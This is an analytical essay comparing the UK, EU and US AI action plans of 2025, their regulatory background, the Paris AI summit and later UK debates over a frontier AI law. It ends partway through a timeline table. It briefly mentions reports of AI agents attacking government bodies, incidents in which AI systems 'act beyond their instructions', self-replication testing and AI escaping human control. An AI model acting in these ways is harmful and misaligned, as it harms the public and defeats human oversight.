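# Growth-first AI action plans in the UK, the EU and the US

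## AI governance before the 2025 plans

In 2025 the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States each published a plan to speed up the building and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government released the AI Opportunities Action Plan (the UK plan) on 13 January. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the AI Continent Action Plan (the EU plan) on 9 April, and the White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the US plan) on 23 July. All three plans are growth-first, meaning that faster building and use of AI is the main aim of policy, and safety measures are judged partly by whether they help or slow it.

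Less than two years before the plans, the three governments signed a joint warning about the dangers of advanced AI. They were then working, in different ways, on risk-focused governance, which starts from the harms AI may cause and sets duties, tests or limits to prevent them. The plans came out within little more than six months of one another, which raises the question of whether the governments moved away from risk rules together. The answer depends partly on what rules each already had, and these differed greatly.

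### Risk-focused governance in 2023 and 2024

Governments came closest to a common position at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration focused chiefly on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

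The signatories made modest commitments. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own risk-based policies at home, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". They encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities. Nobody took on a binding duty, meaning a legal obligation on a developer or user of AI that an authority can enforce. The signatories also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so a government that later put growth first could cite a text it had already signed.

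The summit led to new institutions. The UK turned an existing taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the United States set up a counterpart at about the same time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces AISI to a £100 million taskforce of early 2023 whose original purpose was to secure British capabilities in AI and spread their use. Ministers redirected it towards safety only that summer. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, large developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voluntarily promised to adopt frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier models tolerable.

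The United States went slightly further than voluntary promises. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and most of this one concerned the agencies' own work. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes the order as applying primarily to government rather than to the private sector.

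The exception was Section 4.2, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the most powerful models they were building or planned to build (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans, who held each model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, this meant any tests they had run on help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and self-replication.

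The order's drafters used compute to decide which models counted. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A model's training compute can be measured by counting the arithmetic operations used to train it. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little under twelve days. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the order covered only systems more advanced than any that existed when Biden signed it.

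Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, an older statute that lets the president collect information on whether industry can supply the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would permanently require quarterly reports on companies' activity that quarter and their plans for the next six months. The bureau justified the reports partly on safety grounds and partly by the need to know whether the government should "stimulate development" of the AI models covered for the defence industry. It had not finalised the rule when Biden left office. Even with the rule in force, companies would only have had to disclose information, including any alarming test results. The order gave officials no power to stop them from training or releasing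 a model.

The EU chose a statute. As Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, most governments' initiatives at the time consisted of ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do, and the European Commission, in *AI Act enters into force* (2024), gave examples of each tier:

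- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans these uses outright. Governments and companies may not, for example, run "social scoring" systems.
- High risk: software for recruitment or medical purposes falls here. Its makers must reduce risks, use good-quality data, inform users clearly and provide for human oversight.
- Transparency risk: a chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
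- Minimal risk: spam filters and most other systems carry no obligations.

This scheme works for software with a known purpose but works poorly for a model such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can write poems, sort job applications or explain chemistry. Legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks. All providers of such models have some documentation duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is the measure here too. Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations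 is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider may argue from the model's actual capabilities that it does not.

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the former American one, and providers whose models exceed it have more obligations. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, they must test their models by attacking them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report to the authorities. Fines under the AI Act can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses and 3% for breaches of other obligations, according to SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*.

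Companies did not have to comply with all of this at once. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gave these original dates:

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring; most other rules; enforcement |
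| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Each member state was also to have at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2026. A sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms test products under relaxed or adapted rules. Under the AI Act, a firm agrees a plan with the authority and tests for a limited time. When the Commission published the EU plan in April 2025, only the bans and a few general provisions applied. The high-risk rules, which affect the largest number of ordinary businesses, were still more than a year away. In 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

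The UK, which hosted the Bletchley safety summit, had the least AI law of the three. Successive Conservative governments had left AI to existing regulators, such as those for finance, data protection and competition, and asked them to apply common principles with a light touch. In a March 2023 white paper, ministers called it premature to regulate the large models behind tools like ChatGPT. Shortly before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak complained that only the developers were testing frontier models and said they should not be "marking their own homework", but in the same speech he declined to rush into regulation. By February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but it did not propose any.

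Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, in which the new government listed its planned laws, repeated the idea more vaguely. This was the first time a governing party in Britain had proposed binding rules for frontier developers instead of voluntary requests, though Ritchie and colleagues do not regard it as a radical break with the Conservatives. Ministers had still not published a bill when the UK plan appeared six months later. The UK therefore had only a promise that it could still drop, while the United States had had a reporting duty and the EU had a law with fines.

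### What put growth first

Growth had always been one of the aims of AI policy. The UK's 2021 strategy aimed to make the country an AI "superpower", and Ritchie and colleagues note that the EU's 2018 strategy also sought economic benefits. In 2024 and early 2025, each government reordered its priorities for its own reasons.

The turning point in Brussels was a report on the whole economy, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (September 2024). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, to explain why Europe was falling behind. Draghi attributed much of the productivity gap with the United States to technology. He argued that Europe had largely missed the commercial gains of the internet and was about to do the same with AI. He estimated that the EU needed at least €750 billion to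 €800 billion of extra investment every year. He also blamed regulation, counting around a hundred EU laws aimed at technology and naming the AI Act among the burdens on smaller firms. He recommended simpler and more uniform rules, shared regulatory sandboxes, and more public computing power for start-ups, but he did not ask the EU to repeal the Act.

Some evidence supported the complaint about uncertainty. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites an analysis of more than a hundred AI systems by the appliedAI Institute for Europe. The institute classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. A firm with a system in the last group did not know whether it faced the Act's strictest requirements or almost none. This uncertainty was a reason for clearer guidance at least as much as for weaker rules, and after Draghi's report people in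 Brussels drew both conclusions.

In 2023 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, warned of weak productivity growth and stagnant business investment. Labour came to power in 2024 promising to revive growth, and said it had found a £22 billion shortfall in that year's budget. In August it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. With little public money to spend, ministers needed private investment, much of it American. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing such investment may be one reason why the promised AI bill did not appear. Peter Kyle had demanded binding rules as an opposition spokesman, but as technology secretary he spoke of showing "humility" towards companies that spent more on innovation than the British state did. In October 2024 the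 government opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals for new products.

In July 2024, Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had led the preparations for the Bletchley summit, to write the UK plan. This was before Draghi published his report and more than three months before the American election.

That election brought the sharpest change. Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and a week after the UK plan came out. The order was one of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda listed in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which the White House sent to Congress. The stated reasons for the revocations concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and did not mention AI.

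Trump made the argument about AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy, which the agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind as far as the law allowed. He also gave the advisers 180 days to deliver an action plan. The policy statement contains no separate goal of making AI safe, so anyone who wanted to keep a safety measure had to argue that it served dominance or at least did not obstruct it.

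### What kind of document each plan is

None of the three plans is a law or creates a binding duty by itself. Clifford wrote the UK plan as an independent adviser, and the government published a response accepting his recommendations, nearly all of them in full. That acceptance is a political commitment, so Members of Parliament can embarrass a minister who abandons it, but no court will enforce it. To place a duty on a company, the government would still need an Act of Parliament or powers from an earlier Act.

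The EU plan is a communication, the form in which the Commission announces what it intends to do. Unlike regulations, directives and decisions, a communication cannot be legally binding under the EU treaties. The AI Act is a regulation, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" according to its last article (*Article 113*, reproduced by activeMind.legal). The Commission could therefore use its plan to promise changes to the Act, but to make them it had to propose a new regulation and win the agreement of the European Parliament and of the member states' governments in the Council.

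The US plan is a White House policy paper that makes recommendations to federal agencies. Of the three plans, it is the closest to an instruction, because the president directs most of the agencies concerned and many of them can act under powers they already hold. But they can spend only what Congress has given them, and new obligations for private companies generally need a statute or a formal rule. Order 14179, which commissioned the paper, binds officials but gives nobody outside government a right to enforce it in court. It is also easy to undo, as was Biden's order, which included a reporting duty and lasted less than fifteen months.

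## The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025

Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations, and ministers responded to all of them on the day they published his plan. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) marked 47 as "Agree" and two as "Partially agree". For the remaining one, on copyright, it referred to a consultation. Many of the agreements only promise to "explore" or "scope" an idea, so the count somewhat overstates what the government committed to.

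Clifford divided the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) into three parts. The first and longest (recommendations 1 to 30) covers computing power, data, skilled people and regulation, which he called foundations. The second (31 to 49) aims to get public services and businesses to use AI. The third contains only recommendation 50, which proposes a state unit to back British companies at the frontier of AI. Throughout, he wanted ministers to ask whether a measure helped people "trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK". He also listed Britain's leadership on AI safety among its economic strengths.

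### The asymmetric bet

Clifford's case for spending early rests on what he called a "crucial asymmetric bet", meaning one where the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. He admitted that nobody knew what AI would look like in ten years. He thought that experts, on balance, expected rapid progress to continue, but he tried to build an argument that would hold even if they were wrong. The risks from "underinvesting and underpreparing", he wrote, seemed much greater than the risks from the opposite. Spelled out, with one premise he left unstated, the argument runs like this:

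1. If AI progress slows, Britain still benefits greatly from using existing models more widely, and it keeps the infrastructure and the trained people.
2. If progress continues, countries with a stake in advanced AI will shape the future of science, technology and work. Other countries will watch foreigners make those decisions.
3. Britain can obtain such a stake by investing now (unstated).
4. Britain risks much less by investing too much than by investing too little.

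If all four premises hold, investing is the better choice in both cases, so the forecast hardly matters. Decision theorists call such a choice dominant.

The evidence for the premises is uneven. On the size of the benefits, Clifford cited an estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. His source was *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First, so the figure may not be neutral. On continued progress, he pointed out that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2019, and he expected similar growth by 2029. The third premise is weaker, because Clifford conceded that the leading firms were so far ahead that private investors alone would not fund a British challenger in the next two or three years. He gave no estimate for the fourth, although data centres can stand half empty and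 he described Britain's finances as tight.

Neither side of the bet includes the harms that AI itself may cause. "Risk" in that passage mostly means the risk of missing out, though "underpreparing" could perhaps include being unready for dangers. Clifford wrote elsewhere that government must protect citizens from the most significant risks, but "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". He never returned to the bet to weigh those risks.

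There is a reasonable case for leaving out harms that would occur whether or not Britain invests in AI. Companies in other countries build most frontier models, and a criminal abroad can use one to attack a British hospital either way. On this view, investment leaves that danger unchanged and gives Britain some say over it. But harms that grow with Britain's own choices belong in the calculation. The more hospitals and ministries rely on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the more damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do. A British frontier company would also be one more developer advancing AI capabilities. If these harms are large enough, investing heavily is no longer clearly better in the case where progress continues.

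The bet also leaves open how much to regulate. A government could accept every premise, build the data centres and still require developers to test their models before release. The same style of reasoning even supports precaution. If progress slows, few models will be dangerous enough to fall under frontier rules, so the rules will be little burden, whereas having no rules could do great harm if progress continues. An opponent would answer that such rules drive developers away, an argument British ministers were making by the end of 2026.

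AI progress had continued by 12 October 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems "act beyond their instructions". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) also listed deepfake fraud, blackmail with faked nude images and AI-enabled cyberattacks among the harms people already faced.

### Recommendations 23 to 30

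Clifford began section 1.4, on regulation, by calling Britain's "pro-innovation approach" a strength compared with "more regulated jurisdictions". But he also argued that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest, and that regulatory sandboxes had helped financial technology start-ups.

**Frontier models (23).** Clifford asked the government to keep supporting and expanding AISI. He also urged ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models, but didn't say what the rules should contain or whether they should be set in law. His priority was that any regulation should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. Developers were voluntarily giving AISI access to unreleased models, and they might become more guarded if a law made AISI an enforcer. But while access is voluntary, a company that dislikes AISI's findings can stop cooperating.

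Ministers went further than Clifford had. They promised to consult by spring 2025 on legislation to deal with "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models. They also said they intended to make AISI a statutory body, with its existence and powers set out in law by Parliament. Their first reason for legislating was to support growth by giving businesses certainty, and their second was to protect the public. On the day the UK adopted its growth plan, its official policy was still to legislate for frontier AI.

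**Copyright (24).** Text and data mining means copying and analysing large collections of works with software, as developers do when they train a model. British law allows this without the owner's permission only for non-commercial research. EU law also allows commercial mining, unless the owner has opted out. Clifford wanted British rules "at least as competitive as the EU", using one of the more regulated jurisdictions as his benchmark. He said uncertainty over the rules had gone on too long and was hurting both AI developers and the creative industries. Ministers neither agreed nor disagreed. They promised a copyright regime that would support both sides, though how to do so was in dispute, and cited the consultation they had already opened.

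Almost two years later, they had still not settled the question. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) found no plans on AI and copyright in the King's Speech of May 2026. That autumn, Narayan used the unreformed law in an argument about safety. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he told an audience at the Labour Party conference that copyright made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He said the country also lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human control, and concluded that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence.

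John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on their own or licensed material, and those who copy without a licence mainly risk a civil lawsuit. The law also does little about models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. If Narayan is right about the practical effect, copyright is keeping frontier training out of Britain but not the resulting models. That would undermine Clifford's hope of a British frontier company without protecting anyone from a dangerous model.

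**Regulators and assurance (25, 26, 27, 29 and 30).** Three of these recommendations concern Britain's existing regulators, and two deal with supporting institutions.

| Recommendation | Clifford's request | The government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Fund regulators to build up AI expertise | Agreed. Departments would ask regulators what they needed before the 2025 Spending Review. Ministers named no sum |
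| 26 | Put safe AI innovation into departments' guidance to all regulators | Agreed, but only where departments saw a problem and the law allowed such guidance |
| 27 | Speed up AI in priority sectors, with sandboxes for products such as driverless cars and drones | Agreed. The Regulatory Innovation Office would help choose the sectors |
| 29 | Invest in assurance: tools that check whether an AI system works as claimed | Agreed. Ministers would "seek to prioritise" more money for AISI's safety grants |
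| 30 | Consider how to use the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI | Agreed to work with the institute, with an update in autumn 2025 |

**Growth reports and a central body (28).** Clifford wanted ministers to make every regulator publish a yearly report on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, with figures such as how quickly it issued guidance and decided on licences. A regulator would score well on these figures by approving products quickly, but would get no credit for spotting and blocking a dangerous one.

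He suspected that reporting might not change regulators' behaviour enough. If the evidence confirmed this, he suggested, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and legal powers to license pilots of AI products. Its licences would override sector rules, and it would take on liability for all related risks. For example, a company could use such a licence to try a diagnostic tool that the medicines regulator had not approved in a few hospitals, and the state would presumably compensate any patients the tool harmed.

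This is the most radical idea in the section and the only one in which Clifford considered who should pay when AI does damage. Taking liability away from the company would remove one of its reasons to be careful. The licensing body would have that reason instead, since it would bear the cost of a reckless licence, but Clifford also wanted its mandate to favour taking risks. He proposed trying the approach on a small scale first, for specific applications.

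Ministers marked the recommendation "Agree" but softened it, saying that departments would "request" reports, and only from regulators with significant AI activities. The response does not mention the central body. In May 2026, however, the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that takes up part of the idea. DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) describes powers to create sandboxes across the economy. Osborne Clarke adds that firms could test AI products in them while the government temporarily relaxed existing rules.

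### Recommendation 50 and UK Sovereign AI

In the plan's third part, Clifford moved from removing obstacles to proposing direct government intervention. He wrote that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier. He did not expect the market to produce them, so he looked to Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board, which steered investment in the 1960s. He proposed a British equivalent called UK Sovereign AI, a unit with a mandate to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI.

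The unit would make deals with companies. It could offer them direct investment, sites for data centres (including in the planned AI Growth Zones), access to valuable public data, help bringing in foreign staff, and close contact with the national security agencies. In exchange, Britain would get "economic upside" and influence over how frontier AI is governed. Clifford did not define that influence. It might mean a seat on the board, a right to test models before release or a veto over certain uses, which would give Britain very different amounts of control.

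Profit and influence can also conflict. A government that owns part of a frontier company gains when the company grows faster, but also decides whether to slow it down with safety rules. Clifford proposed no separation between the investor and the regulator. However, an owner may learn about problems earlier than an outside regulator would, and a country that hosts few frontier developers has little else to bargain with.

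Ministers agreed to create a "function". They listed the same kinds of help as Clifford except direct investment, but they introduced the list with "including", so they did not rule it out. They mentioned national champions and securing a stake, but left out Clifford's demand for influence over governance.

The government was still working on the economic half in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package to help British AI firms expand. On the same day, Smith (2026) noted in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the UK had no general-purpose model developer and depended on American and Chinese models. Clifford had counted Google DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", but the London-based company has an American owner. Britain still had no sizeable stake of the kind that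 was supposed to give it influence, and its dependence on foreign models became central to the argument over the frontier law.

### What became of the frontier law

In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for frontier AI developers, and in January 2025 it promised to consult on them. On 13 May 2026 the King's Speech listed 37 bills, and IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted that none of them was an AI bill. The government had chosen to put AI measures into laws for particular sectors.

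Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer and disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for most of the plan. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that in July members of the House of Lords pressed the new government to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science.

Pressure for a law then grew, partly because of reports that AI agents built by American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Ministers' statements varied. In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the party conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain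 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, though he had no legal power to make them comply.

On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament and protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives the amendment's stated purpose as finding out how AI cybersecurity incidents occur and preventing them from recurring, and reports that detailed regulations and a consultation will follow.

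Smith reads the clause much more broadly. She argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests and punish those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced such a wide power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. If she is right about its scope, the bill could create binding duties for some frontier developers, but those duties would depend on who used their models in Britain. Labour's original promise covered the companies building the most powerful models.

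The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest rejection of a frontier law on 6 December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. His two main reasons were that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own, since much of the race was between the United States and China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

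Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK created a new regulator, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. That access was already uncertain in October, when Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" it. Clifford had wanted frontier rules to protect AISI's relationships with developers, but by December 2026 officials were treating those relationships as a reason not to create a new regulator.

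Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She presents the figures as a warning about regulation, but they also count against the idea that frontier rules would cut a country off from new models altogether. The EU has a binding AI law, yet developers still released about nine in ten models there without delay, only slightly fewer than in Britain, which had no such law. The comparison is imperfect, because the EU is a much larger market and companies have more reason to accept its rules.

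Byrne answered Reynolds's second reason by saying that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both men have a point. Parliament can impose conditions on a product that British hospitals or banks buy, as it does for imported cars. But it cannot easily control what a company trains and tests in California, so a British law would do little about a model that escaped or was stolen before it went on sale. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had recently called for testing before release to become the norm. Governments could pursue that by agreement as well as by law.

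Burnham has said he will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to put AI "centre stage", and that a new global code will follow. Reynolds's objection to acting alone would not apply in the G20, since the United States and China are both members.

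## The Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

World leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, four weeks after the UK published its plan. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India chaired the summit. It was the only occasion between the UK plan in January and the EU plan in April when the British, American and European authorities all stated their positions in the same place. The EU signed the summit's declaration, but the UK and the United States did not, although both had endorsed the earlier Bletchley Declaration.

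### A broader agenda

The Bletchley and Seoul summits had centred on the safety of frontier models. A minister told Parliament that the safety frameworks developers promised at Seoul were due before the Paris summit (*Parliamentary Debate*, Streetguide's copy of the official record). The 16 companies had also promised not to release new models if the risks were too high.

The French organisers planned a wider agenda than that of the earlier summits. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists its five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier risks could be discussed under trust or governance but no longer had their own topic.

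France had industrial reasons for the change. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, wrote seven months before the summit that Macron wanted a European "third way", separate from the United States and China. He favoured open innovation, in which a few large American companies could not keep challengers out. A country trying to catch up has less to gain from a summit about limiting the most advanced models.

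### What the signatories agreed to

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) set out its signatories' shared priorities. Reuters, in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, quoted two of them: making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and making it sustainable. Another was to widen access to AI to narrow the digital divide between countries. The statement also recorded that the signatories had discussed AI's energy use, a first for these summits.

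The summit statement created no binding duties, as the European Commission had told member states in November 2024. Like the texts of the earlier summits, it covers only civil uses of AI. It lists safety among other desirable qualities, whereas the Bletchley signatories had described particular dangers in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Transformer's article *Leaked* found that a draft dated 30 January barely mentioned AI's risks.

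The signatories included China, France, India, Japan, Canada and Australia. On the day, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) reported 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries. Macron had said that governments could still sign in the hours after the summit, which may explain the difference.

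### Vance's case against regulation

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), the US vice-president said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, on the scale of the steam engine, but only if innovators took risks. He said too much regulation would deter them and could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also argued that the countries that built power plants and chip factories would do best, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not help them. He accepted that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but said "focus matters".

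Vance also argued that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule protects the public or the incumbents. This is a fair worry about rules that apply to every firm, because a small company has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork. It applies less well to frontier rules based on compute. Biden's reporting duty, for example, would have spared nearly all of the start-ups and graduate students whom Vance wanted to protect.

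He named two European laws. He associated the Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, with censorship. He said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, burdened smaller firms with "endless legal compliance costs". He didn't mention the AI Act, but he said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and the AI Act applies to American developers that sell in Europe.

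Along with this warning, Vance announced that the Trump administration was writing an action plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", and he invited other countries to follow the same model "if it makes sense for your nations". He also wanted international rules, provided they encouraged the technology instead of strangling it. He made this public appeal for looser rules two months before the EU plan and five months before the American one.

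### Von der Leyen's "European way"

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, shared Vance's wish for speed in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). She said that the earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was now time to act. She rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the AI race to the United States and China, arguing that the frontier kept moving and most industries had barely begun to use AI.

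Von der Leyen therefore wanted Europe to concentrate on bringing AI into industry, where Europe has unusual data and know-how, and to rely on open-source models and cooperation between countries. Start-ups would get access to public supercomputers. Researchers and companies would train very large models together at much larger "gigafactories", much as physicists share the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. To fund this, she launched InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion from public and private sources.

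Von der Leyen defended the AI Act partly on economic grounds. She argued that AI needs people's confidence and that the Act gives companies one set of safety rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national ones. Vance saw regulation mainly as a burden on innovators, while von der Leyen thought a common rulebook could reduce companies' costs and help them sell their products. How much it saves depends on how many member states would otherwise have passed their own laws, which nobody can observe.

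She then promised to make things easier for business, saying "we have to cut red tape. And we will." She did not say which requirements would go. Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*, wrote that Brussels "appeared to align with Washington". The two speeches had much in common, but American influence is not needed to explain the promise, since Draghi had called for simpler rules five months earlier, when Biden was still president. She also stood by the AI Act, whose first bans had taken effect nine days before her speech.

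### Two refusals

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, but ministers and spokesmen said for months that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street also told reporters that the declaration did not reflect Britain's positions on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

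The United States gave no official reason for not signing the declaration. Reuters noted no immediate explanation, and Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* cites reports that American officials disliked some of the wording, which included the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

The UK apparently wanted more substance on governance and security, while Vance's speech suggests that the United States wanted less regulation. The Law Gazette concluded that the two had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". Their positions on sustainability also suggest different reasons, since the word reportedly troubled Washington, while Britain signed a separate sustainability agreement in Paris. Feryal Clark, the British AI minister, listed that agreement in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark,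 2025), along with agreements on cybersecurity and the effects of AI on the workforce.

Even so, the British explanation was vague. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The restriction to civil uses does not fully explain the refusal. Britain had accepted the same restriction at the earlier summits, and the Bletchley signatories had still described how civilian models could threaten security. British negotiators could have asked for similar wording in Paris. Clark said they had "worked hard" to agree a text that balanced opportunity with security, but she did not say what they had proposed.

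Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records a House of Lords debate on 29 April in which Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the government was going backwards after Bletchley and Seoul. The science minister, Lord Vallance, said it was "most certainly not". Baroness Kramer then asked which words Britain had wanted removed, and Vallance offered to write to her with the "precise details".

In July, another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), wrote to a different peer, repeating the February explanation almost word for word but giving no such details. She added that the government still intended to legislate on AI, but that any law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". By December 2026, Reynolds was citing the need for international action as a reason not to pass a frontier AI law at all.

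### Contact between London and Washington

Reporters asked almost at once whether Britain had simply followed the United States. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions earlier reports that Britain would stay out after American officials raised concerns about the wording. The order of events is partly known:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Date of the draft that Transformer obtained. Its article, which came out before the summit, called an American signature unlikely |
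| 4 February | The Commission sends the final text to the EU's member states |
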